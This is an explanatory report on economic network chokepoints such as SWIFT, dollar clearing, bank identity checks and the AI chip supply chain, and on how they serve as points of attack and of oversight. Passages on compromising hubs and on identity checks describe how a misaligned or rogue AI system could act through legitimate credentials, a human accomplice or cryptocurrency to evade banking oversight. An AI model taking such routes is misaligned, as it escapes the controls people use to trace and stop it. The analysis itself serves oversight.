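# Infrastructure Chokepoints and Advanced AI: Points of Attack and Points of Oversight

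## How economic networks form hubs and what control of a hub allows

An infrastructure chokepoint is a point in an economic network that many participants depend on and cannot quickly replace. International payments, advanced computer chips, cloud computing and freight all have such points. Some are organisations, such as SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks worldwide send each other payment instructions. Others are places, such as a strait or the landing station of an undersea cable. A company can also be a chokepoint if nobody else makes its product in quantity.

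Whoever controls a hub can watch everyone who uses it, refuse to serve some of them, or disrupt them all at once. Governments have used this power against banks, companies and other states for more than two decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because few companies supply compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. A point at which a government can observe or restrict the development or use of AI is an oversight lever. The same point is also part of the economy's attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker can enter, mislead or disrupt a system. The attacker could be a criminal, a state or an AI system.

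### How hubs form

A network consists of points, or nodes, and the links between them. A hub is a node with far more links than most others, through which much of the traffic passes. The older mathematical models of networks had almost no hubs. In the best known of them, the random graph of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so almost every node has close to the average number of links.

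*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) found that nodes with very many links were far more common in several real networks than the random graph model predicts. The networks included about 212,000 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, about 326,000 web pages, and the electricity grid of the western United States.

Their explanation has two ingredients. One is growth: new members keep joining. The other is preferential attachment: new members tend to connect to those that are already well connected. The author of a new web page links to pages that many others link to, and a scientist cites papers that are already famous. In the model, one new node arrives at each step and makes a fixed number of links, *m*. The probability that a given link goes to node *i* is

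Π(*i*) = *k*ᵢ / Σⱼ *k*ⱼ

where *k*ᵢ is the number of links that node *i* already has and the sum runs over all existing nodes. Suppose three members have two links, one link and one link. The next newcomer picks the first member with probability one half and each of the others with probability one quarter. If it picks the first, that member now has three links and everyone else has one, so its advantage over any single rival has grown from double to triple.

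Small early leads compound in this way. At time *t*, a node that joined at time *t*ᵢ has on average *m*(*t*/*t*ᵢ)^½ links, so a node from step 10 will always have about ten times as many links as one from step 1,000. Over the whole network, the share of nodes with *k* links settles at 2*m*²/*k*³, a power law in which each doubling of *k* divides the share by eight. In a random graph the share falls faster, exponentially, and nodes with a hundred times the average number of links practically never occur.

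Barabási and Albert also tested growth and preference separately. The power law and the hubs disappeared when the network grew without preference. When it had preference but did not grow, a power law appeared at first, but links accumulated until every node was linked to every other.

Researchers dispute how many real networks follow this law. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that earlier models contained the same mechanism under the name "cumulative advantage", and that researchers often take a power law as evidence that preferential attachment produced it. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) statistically tests the power law on nearly 1,000 data sets (networks that follow it are usually called "scale-free"). Only 4% showed the strongest evidence for it and 52% the weakest, though a few technological networks clearly passed. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov,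 van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) replied that real data always contain noise, and that scale-free networks are much less rare under a definition that allows for it.

This disagreement matters little for economic hubs. The usual starting point for explaining power over hubs is the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, which needs only the weaker claim that links are very unequally distributed. Their paper *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) adds reasons for this inequality that are specific to business. Many services have network effects, which make them more valuable to each user as more people use them. Large providers often have lower costs. A company at the centre also learns more than its rivals, which gives others a reason to connect to it. Once a hub exists, a competitor with a better product still has to persuade many users to move at the same time,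 because nobody gains by moving alone.

Governments are wary of depending on each other, yet they let their banks and companies join networks with a foreign hub. Drezner (2021), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that this happened because private firms and non-profit bodies built most of these networks and aroused less suspicion than a state-owned company would have. The states at the centre were also slow to recognise the power their position gave them. US Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive, and were later surprised by how potent the sanctions were.

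Some chokepoints have little to do with attachment. A supplier can hold a near-monopoly because rival plants are expensive and slow to build, and it is then a chokepoint even if it has only a few customers.

### Random failure and deliberate attack

Ten banks that can reach each other only through a central clearing house form a network of eleven points, with one hub and ten spokes. Eleven banks in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, form a network of the same size without a hub. The table shows how many pairs in each network can still communicate after one point is lost, and the average number of steps between them.

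| Network | Points left | Pairs still in contact | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and ten spokes, intact | 11 | 55 of 55 | 1.8 |
| One spoke lost | 10 | 45 of 45 | 1.8 |
| Hub lost | 10 | 0 of 45 | none |
| Ring of eleven, intact | 11 | 55 of 55 | 3.0 |
| Any one point of the ring lost | 10 | 45 of 45 | 3.7 |

If one point in the hub network fails at random, the chance that it is the hub is one in eleven. In the other ten cases, the surviving banks stay connected. But an attacker who knows the layout can target the hub and cut off all ten banks from each other. The ring is slower in normal use and slightly slower still after any loss, but losing any one point does not disconnect the rest. An attacker has to remove at least two points to split it, and even then the banks within each piece can still reach each other.

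In large networks too, hubs protect against accidental failures but create a weakness that an informed attacker can exploit. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, built two model networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each, one with hubs and one with links spread roughly evenly among the nodes. They then deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest route between those that remained. In the network with hubs, deleting 5% of the nodes at random did not change this average, but deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. Once the best-connected 18% were gone, the network broke into small clusters. The evenly connected network did not break up until it had lost about 28% of its nodes, and it hardly mattered whether they were deleted at random or in order of importance.

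The same team repeated the test on a map of the internet of that time, which had 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Deleting a random 2.5% of the nodes, several times the actual failure rate of internet routers, left the average route length unchanged. Deleting the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and at about 3% the network broke into fragments. These simulations treat every loss as permanent, so they describe a network's layout but not how long an outage would last. They also leave out overload, which can add to the damage when traffic crowds onto the surviving routes.

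Accidents sometimes damage hubs. About 300 undersea cables carry 97% of the internet traffic between continents, and in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt. Farrell and Newman recount that this shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

### The panopticon and chokepoint effects

Destroying a hub harms everyone who uses it, often including the attacker, and a state that controls one usually has better options. Farrell and Newman argue in steps about what these options are, and critics usually dispute a particular step.

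They first argue that networks constrain their members. A bank that wants to send money abroad has to use the system that other banks use, whatever it thinks of that system. They then argue that the main global networks of finance and information are highly unequal, and that competition has made them more so. Finally, they argue that the hubs lie mostly in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, because American and other Western companies led the innovations that the latest wave of globalisation relied on. A few states therefore have authority over points that everybody else has to use.

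Such a state can gain two kinds of power. The *panopticon effect* is the information that control of a hub gives about everyone who uses it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people could observe all the others. In the network of ten banks, every message goes through the clearing house, so its operator can see the traffic of all 45 pairs. A bank in the ring is on the shortest route for only 10 of the 45 pairs formed by the other ten banks. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to cut a user off from a network by denying it access to the hub. If the clearing house refuses to serve one bank, that bank can no longer reach any of the others, whereas a bank in the ring that is refused by one neighbour can send its messages round the other way.

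Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, and its military planners could see where strategic goods were going. It also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade depended on, and it drew up extensive plans to use this against its enemies' economies.

To use these powers, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. States that share jurisdiction over the hubs have to act together. A state also needs domestic institutions that are able to act, which means an agency with the right legal powers and no law or strong political norm in the way. A state may therefore be able to use a hub to watch others but not to cut them off, or the other way round. European privacy law, for example, restricts how much data internet providers may collect and keep, which makes it harder for European governments to watch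 others through them.

Farrell and Newman contrast financial messaging with internet communications. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and cut states out of it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union, both of which had power over it. In internet communications, the United States could conduct surveillance even when its allies objected. It had legal authority to make technology companies hand over records about foreigners, and telecommunications companies helped it collect data in bulk. But it had no institution that could order those companies to cut other states out of the network.

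The contrast is useful, but the evidence for its second half is mixed. Successive US administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests, so they had little wish to close it to anyone. This single case cannot show whether they lacked the power or the will. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) describes a partial exception involving WikiLeaks, the organisation that publishes secret documents. Under US pressure, payment companies stopped handling its donations, it lost its web domain and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. The target was a single user rather than a country, and the owners of the hubs did the work themselves, but informal pressure still achieved a chokepoint effect on the internet.

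### The liberal reply

Farrell and Newman wrote against the liberal tradition in international relations, which expected global networks to spread power out. Its best-known authors are Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. *Globalization* (Keohane and Nye, 2000) described a world of ever denser networks across continents. They acknowledged that dependence was often lopsided, but stressed how far trouble in one place can travel. The financial crisis of 1997 began in Thailand and spread to South Korea and Indonesia. Before it was over, Russia had defaulted on its debt and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had arranged the rescue of an American hedge fund.

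Nye used this to object to the picture of hub and spokes in 2002, in The Christian Science Monitor's *US is not the world's hub*. He argued that there are several hubs, since Europe and Japan are alternative centres of trade, and London, Frankfurt and Tokyo matter for capital as New York does. The country at the centre depends on the others, so it is exposed too. Many important links, such as those between Gabon and Paris, bypass the supposed hub. A go-between has power only while the parties on either side have no direct connection, and those gaps fill in as the internet makes direct connections cheap.

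The last point is the most serious, because nine additional links would be enough to join the ten banks in a chain and keep them all in contact without the clearing house. Farrell and Newman answer that the banks have no reason to pay for those links while the clearing house is cheap and everyone already uses it.

So far, American dominance has differed by network. By 2019 a large share of the world's data passed through the servers of a handful of American companies, although Nye had expected American dominance of the internet to decline as users abroad came to outnumber those in the United States. A growing number of users does not by itself move the hub, just as an eleventh and a twelfth bank would not weaken the clearing house. Trade in goods fits Nye's picture much better. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13% of global imports, and a country that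 loses the American market can sell elsewhere.

Stuster adds that Farrell and Newman caricature their opponents somewhat, since Keohane had always treated cooperation as a process full of conflict. The two sides are also closer on timing than they first appear. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and accept that users will leave once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits. The remaining dispute is over how long that takes, which varies by product.

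### When a dependency is a chokepoint

Drezner warns that officials and commentators have come to describe almost any dependence as a weapon. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations names three features that distinguish a true chokepoint from other dependences: one country or group of close allies has a near-monopoly, customers cannot find a substitute in the short term, and the country or group can inflict much more pain on the target than it suffers itself.

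Fishman uses "near-monopoly" to mean close to 90% of a market. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, the American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and missiles. Control of the American import market falls far short of a near-monopoly. In 2025, US tariffs sharply reduced what Brazil and China sold to the United States, but both countries still set annual records for total exports.

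A product whose supply is concentrated in one country is not a chokepoint if buyers can soon find a substitute. In January 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its medical masks from China, and stores ran out when China kept its output for itself. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace because a typical mining project takes nine years to begin production. For services, network effects rather than construction time make substitution slow. Anyone can design a new payment system, but it is of little use until others join.

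Canada illustrates the third test. It sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, because its pipelines are fixed in place. But American refineries, power grids and car factories depend on Canadian supplies, and one economist put the cost of a 25% tariff at about $700 per American household. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1%. China's position in rare earths is far more one-sided. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of the metals and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of one of the metals, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

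The tests need care, as one of Fishman's own examples shows. He calls the Strait of Hormuz the world's most important geographic chokepoint, although only about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through it, far less than 90%. The strait qualifies as a near-monopoly only if the market is the transport of oil and gas out of the Persian Gulf, for which he says there is no other route. Whether something counts as a near-monopoly thus depends on how narrowly one defines the market, and someone who wants to find a chokepoint can usually define it narrowly enough. The substitution test is harder to manipulate because it depends on what a particular customer could do next month.

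Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the Strait of Hormuz, because doing so would also block its own oil exports. In 2026 Iran hit a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers from other Gulf states then stayed away, while those carrying Iranian oil kept sailing.

### Owning, commanding or compromising a hub

Iran could stop those ships without owning them or getting a court order. Farrell and Newman's theory is about states with jurisdiction, but there are three ways to hold power over a hub, which differ in what they allow and how they end.

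The owner of a hub has the most direct control over it, because the owner runs it. In the ordinary course of business, a cloud company sees some of what its customers do, sets the terms of service and can close an account, as Amazon did with WikiLeaks. But the owner's control is limited because it has to obey the law and wants to keep its customers.

A government with legal authority over a hub acts through the hub's owner, which it can order to hand over records or refuse a customer. The Treasury's subpoenas to SWIFT are an example. This power can cover every hub in a country at once, and it lasts as long as the law and the institutions behind it. Using it also leaves traces, because at least the owner knows about the order.

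Someone who compromises a hub can read, alter or stop what passes through it without the owner's consent. They need neither own the hub nor have jurisdiction over it, though even governments with ample legal authority have compromised hubs. Farrell and Newman describe how US intelligence tapped the data flows between Google's facilities in different countries without the company's knowledge. Compromise is often partial, because someone who can read messages cannot necessarily block them. It is also precarious, because an owner who discovers the intrusion can try to close the way in.

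The distinction matters for AI because an AI system has no jurisdiction over anyone. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, and may do so while working for a company under normal supervision. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over time outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. Either could gain power over a hub by compromising it from outside. A misaligned system may have a simpler way, since the hub's owner may already have given it access to do a job. It then has part of the owner's power without breaking in, and acts on the hub with a legitimate user's credentials.

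## Payment messages, dollar clearing and identity checks

An exporter in Kenya sells $100,000 worth of tea to a wholesaler in Pakistan. Because the price is in dollars, the payment goes through the United States, even though neither company is American and the tea never goes there. The payment passes through two hubs, SWIFT and the small group of American institutions that clear dollars.

### One payment, step by step

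The first check happens when the wholesaler opens its account, long before the sale. Its bank in Karachi must carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which a provider is required to do to establish who a customer is before serving it. The bank records the company's registration, its line of business and the people who own or control it. No other participant knows the payer as well. The bank can refuse to open the account, hold back a payment that does not fit the customer's business, or report it to the authorities.

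The Karachi bank sends an instruction through SWIFT to pay for the tea. The message contains the amount and the names of the payer, the recipient and their banks, but it doesn't transfer any money. SWIFT confirms which bank sent the message, delivers it and keeps a record. It handles payment instructions from almost everywhere, but it doesn't have the files banks keep on their customers. It leaves decisions about individual payments to the banks, though it can disconnect a bank altogether.

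The Karachi bank keeps its dollars in an account at a New York bank, called its correspondent bank. The correspondent reads the message and takes $100,000 out of that account. It sees the names of both companies but has probably never dealt with either, so it relies on the Karachi bank's identity check. It can ask questions or reject the payment. It can also close the Karachi bank's account, which would affect all of the bank's customers who need dollars.

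If the exporter's bank in Nairobi keeps its dollars at the same New York bank, that bank only has to adjust two balances in its own books. Otherwise the money has to move between two American banks, usually through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a private system owned by large banks. The operators see which banks are paying each other and how much, and they can deny a bank access. The Nairobi bank then credits the exporter, whose identity it also had to check.

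Banks screen payments for sanctions at several points along this route, comparing the names in the message with lists of people, companies and ships that they may not serve. American banks must apply the US Treasury's list and, depending on the type of sanction, either reject a forbidden payment or freeze the money. A false match delays the payment until someone has looked into it.

SWIFT and dollar clearing are separate chokepoints. SWIFT is based in Belgium and subject to EU law, while dollar clearing is subject to American law. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send instructions by slower means if a correspondent will accept them, but one that loses its American correspondents has to settle in another currency, even though it can still send messages. The two chokepoints are not fully separate, because the banks that run SWIFT themselves rely on the US financial system, as Farrell and Newman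 (2022) point out in *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized*.

### How SWIFT became a hub

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a rival's messaging system. In the early 1970s, they sent each other instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. A group of its competitors in Europe and the United States instead built a system that they would own together. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

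About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, when it carried its first message. Farrell and Newman report that by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Each member needs only one connection to SWIFT, rather than up to 10,999 separate connections to other members.

European competition policy made the hub bigger still. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network to others, and more institutions joined as a result.

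### How governments used SWIFT and the dollar

Governments noticed the value of SWIFT's records well before September 11. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused for most of the decade, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks. But SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, so it could not easily resist the US Treasury's subpoenas after the 2001 attacks. The Treasury used the data secretly until The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006.

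Investigators could start from one suspect and follow payments to people they had not known about. Some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, and the US government sent its secretaries of state and the treasury to defend the programme. In 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first data-sharing agreement. A revised agreement later that year required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request. The European Commission concluded in 2017 that the programme was important and efficient. Outsiders can hardly test that conclusion, and the Commission is part of the EU, whose member states receive some of the results. The records do not cover cash or transfers between two customers of the same bank.

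In 2012, it took only a few months to exclude Iran's banks from SWIFT. In January, an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using SWIFT's system to finance a nuclear weapons programme. In February, a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept Iranian banks as customers, and in March the EU prohibited it from serving the banks on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT then disconnected as many as 30 banks, including Iran's central bank, a step that SWIFT's chief executive called unprecedented.

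Iran also lost access to dollar clearing. Its companies struggled to get paid for oil, exports fell steeply, and some buyers paid in tea, zips and bricks. This is good evidence that exclusion hurts, but it does not show how much of the harm came from losing SWIFT, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year. It may be more telling that the Iranian government made readmission to SWIFT a priority in negotiations over its nuclear programme. The 2015 agreement provided for readmission.

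In 2018 the United States withdrew from that agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, this time against European wishes. SWIFT again removed key Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. American pressure was apparently enough to bring about the removal, even though SWIFT is based in Europe.

The measures against Russia in 2022 were larger but deliberately incomplete. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March. It left Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, connected until June and did not disconnect Gazprombank, because European countries were still paying for Russian oil and gas. The United States cut several large banks off from the dollar, and Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

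Some analysts had feared that removing Russian banks from SWIFT would set off a global crisis like the one after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. In May 2022, Farrell and Newman noted that this had not happened so far. Predictions of Russia's collapse were also too strong. In April the International Monetary Fund expected its economy to shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by no more than about 2%. High energy prices helped Russia, and the EU had left the channel for energy payments open because it needed the energy. A country that sells something its opponents need can expect a similar gap in the sanctions against it.

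### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Governments gave SWIFT orders, but the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016 used the network as an ordinary member would. They broke into the bank's own systems and sent instructions in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept dollar reserves. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

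The 35 instructions totaled $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A bank handling one of these payments, $20 million bound for Sri Lanka, queried a misspelled word in the recipient's name, and that money came back. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million within the year.

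The New York Fed held back the remaining $850 million, partly by luck. Reuters reported that the instructions contained the word "Jupiter", which was part of the Philippine bank branch's address and also the name of a shipping company on the US sanctions list for its links to Iran. The match led Fed staff to look more closely. Their questions reached Dhaka over a weekend, and Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft only when its employees found them.

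According to SWIFT, nobody had broken into its central network. The messages were properly authenticated, which showed that they came from Bangladesh Bank's systems but not that anyone at the bank had meant to send them. Identity checks in the Philippines had also failed to catch that the accounts were in false names. Most of the money was saved because people further along the route thought something looked odd.

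### What financial authorities said about frontier AI in 2026

Banks that can be robbed through their own computers have reason to worry about AI models that are good at finding software flaws. In spring 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced such models and restricted access to the most capable versions. In May the British finance ministry and two financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, said that these models already surpassed skilled human practitioners in cyber operations and were faster and cheaper, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bank of England and two European institutions issued three more warnings on 7 July.

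The measured evidence behind these warnings came mainly from tests. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, relied on a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest models could finish it on the same budget. The ESRB acknowledged that data from real use were limited.

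In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets (Bailey, 2026). Other evidence at the time suggested that the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly for long periods in more demanding real-world conditions. Most known uses had been defensive. Anthropic, for example, reported by late May that its Mythos model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Bailey did not expect these limits to last, because capabilities had repeatedly grown faster than experts predicted and would probably spread to models that anyone can download.

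Concluding from these tests that the whole financial system is in danger requires judgement. The authorities based theirs mainly on how quickly flaws can be exploited and on banks' reliance on the same suppliers. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software usually gives the supplier about 90 days to repair it before making the flaw public. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and banks used that time to test the repair before installing it. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) says AI models need minutes or hours. A bank then has to choose between installing repairs with less testing, which can cause outages, and staying exposed while it tests them.

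Bailey pointed out that this could disrupt the system even without an attack, because banks and suppliers would be changing so much software so quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Neither AI nor an attack was involved, but the incident showed the danger of hasty changes to shared software. The ESRB cites an estimate that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. It was a common-mode failure, meaning that several supposedly separate systems failed at once because they shared a component. The ESRB considers payment and clearing systems especially exposed to such failures because users cannot easily replace these systems.

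The authorities disagreed somewhat about whether attackers or defenders would benefit. The ESRB expected attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to catch up later. It concluded that there was not yet a fully effective way to reduce the risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also described a significant increase in risk, but it left open which side would gain and used three scenarios. According to Bailey, the outcome depends on how fast firms repair their systems, whether new capabilities suit attack or defence better, and how soon malicious users get access to the best models.

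In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), chair of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to submit action plans. There are 110 of these banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each plan had to set out how the bank would repair software faster, detect intrusions better and check that its suppliers were prepared, along with longer-term work such as replacing outdated systems. The ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on information technology from September to February to free up staff. Buch considered the risks themselves familiar but expected AI to increase their speed and scale.

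In late August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, this time as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB's press release (2026) calls the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" that these models raise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey as fearing a loss of confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that, according to the letter, many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models.

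The payment hubs themselves depend on a few suppliers. Two banks may compete and hold accounts at different correspondents, yet run on the same cloud service or the same piece of open-source code. If a supplier's system has a flaw, the banks have to wait for the supplier to repair it. The Bank of England therefore wanted the government to start naming critical third parties, outside suppliers on which so many financial firms depend that regulators supervise them directly. The problem was still unresolved in December, when *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

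These warnings are only partly independent. Bailey signed two of them and heads the institution that published a third. The ECB and the ESRB cite each other, and both the ESRB and the Bank of England drew on tests by the same British institute. Their agreement is good evidence of what senior supervisors believed in mid-2026, but it adds little to the test results as evidence of how likely a successful attack on a payment hub is.

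### Why identity checks matter for overseeing AI

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot open a bank account, sign a contract or own a company. Whenever money moves through a bank, some person or company has to appear as the customer, so banks' identity checks could help with oversight of AI. A rogue AI agent trying to keep itself running would probably need to pay for computing capacity, and perhaps for human labour. If it paid through a bank, investigators could ask the bank whose account it was, freeze the money and see who received it. Some cloud companies also check their customers' identities, so investigators could ask them too.

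A KYC check identifies who is responsible for an account, but not who or what decides on its payments. Companies already let software pay their bills, and their banks usually cannot tell from a payment order whether a person approved it. A misaligned AI system working in a company's accounts department could therefore send money from an account that had passed every check, much as the thieves in 2016 sent instructions from a genuine member of SWIFT. The bank would notice only if the payment looked unusual. The company's own rules on who may approve payments matter more in this case than the bank's knowledge of its customer.

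A human accomplice weakens the identity check for an AI agent outside any company. Someone might open an account for the agent out of sympathy, for pay, or without realising whom they were helping. The check would then correctly identify a person who was not making the decisions. It would still be useful, because the police can question that person and a court can punish them. False identities give investigators much less evidence to follow, as the accounts in the Philippines did. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can get past identity checks themselves.

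Cryptocurrency is a more basic limit on identity checks because it can be used without a bank. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, whether that is a person or a program, so an AI system could hold and spend cryptocurrency directly. Many countries require the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money to identify their customers, so someone who wants dollars often still has to pass an identity check. Most cryptocurrencies also keep a public record of every transfer, which investigators can follow, although it contains no names. But if a seller accepts cryptocurrency and does not ask who is paying, no person or company has to be identified as the buyer.

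## The supply of advanced AI chips

Someone has to own the chips that an AI developer uses, whatever currency the developer pays in. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, in factories that are mostly in Taiwan. Those factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on American software. Since 2022 the United States has used these dependencies to influence who may buy AI chips, including chips that never enter the country.

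### From design software to the server

Engineers need specialised software to arrange the tens of billions of transistors, or tiny switches, in an advanced AI chip and to test the circuit before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of this software. The research firm TrendForce put their combined share at about 74% in 2024. A new supplier would need detailed data about each factory's production process, which chipmakers share with established suppliers long before production starts. In May 2025 the US government ordered the three companies to stop selling to China, then lifted the order in July during trade negotiations.

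Nvidia designs more than 85% of the AI chips on the open market. Many customers have written their programs for Nvidia's software and would have to adapt them to a different chip. The largest customers have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company, mainly in chips of its own design, according to the research group Epoch AI. Many of these chips do not appear in sales figures because Google installs them in its own data centres.

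A factory then prints the circuit onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, using light, in a step called lithography. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on machines that print with it (Ereli, *The Compute Hierarchy*, 2026). Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extraordinarily smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn the idea into a product. A rival would also have to develop its own light source and mirrors, because ASML owns the company that makes the light source and has a close partnership with Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors.

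TSMC fabricates the chips. In the second quarter of 2026 it had a record 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that South Korea's Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. This market includes simple chips for cars and household appliances. Ereli puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%, although that figure comes from a book published in 2022. A new factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its engineers then need years of practice to reduce the number of faulty chips. Samsung's share is less than a tenth of TSMC's even though it also has ASML's best machines.

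An AI chip is only useful if data reach it fast enough, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in large quantities for advanced AI chips. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. These shares can change quickly, but it is hard for another company to enter the market. Even Samsung, with decades of experience in memory, took well over a year to pass Nvidia's tests for one version of HBM.

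Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips. Specialised packaging companies could expand faster than anyone could build a new chip factory, but customers are cautious about switching to them because a packaging mistake ruins an expensive processor and its memory.

The last stage is assembling servers, the computers that hold the chips. Foxconn of Taiwan has said it makes about 40% of AI servers. Quanta and Wistron, also Taiwanese, make similar machines, so a customer that loses one supplier can turn to another. No single server maker is a chokepoint by Fishman's tests, although Taiwan as a whole may be.

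No country controls the entire supply chain for advanced AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that American dominance in these chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. If this is a chokepoint, a group of allies controls it, and the United States needs at least some of them to cooperate.

### Four properties of compute

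Anyone who obtains the file containing an AI model can copy it at almost no cost. Data and algorithms also spread easily, whereas a chip is in one place at a time and is very hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute unusually useful for oversight. Governments could use it to see who is developing advanced AI, direct capacity towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. The argument rests on four properties of compute, which have held up to somewhat different degrees since 2024.

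Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. The largest sites have become even more conspicuous. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips and had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. But seeing a data centre does not reveal what its owner is computing. Developers can also link several sites and use them as one, so the size of any single building is a poorer guide to how much compute they are using.

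Compute is also excludable, meaning that a seller can deny someone access by refusing to hand over the chips. The seller largely loses this power once the chips are delivered. Owners replace their chips every three to six years, so a buyer that loses its supplier can keep using the ones it has. A bank cut off from SWIFT is affected the same day, while an AI developer cut off from Nvidia mainly loses the ability to grow. Renting has made compute less excludable still, since a developer can use chips in another country without owning any, though the United States extended its controls to such remote access in November 2026.

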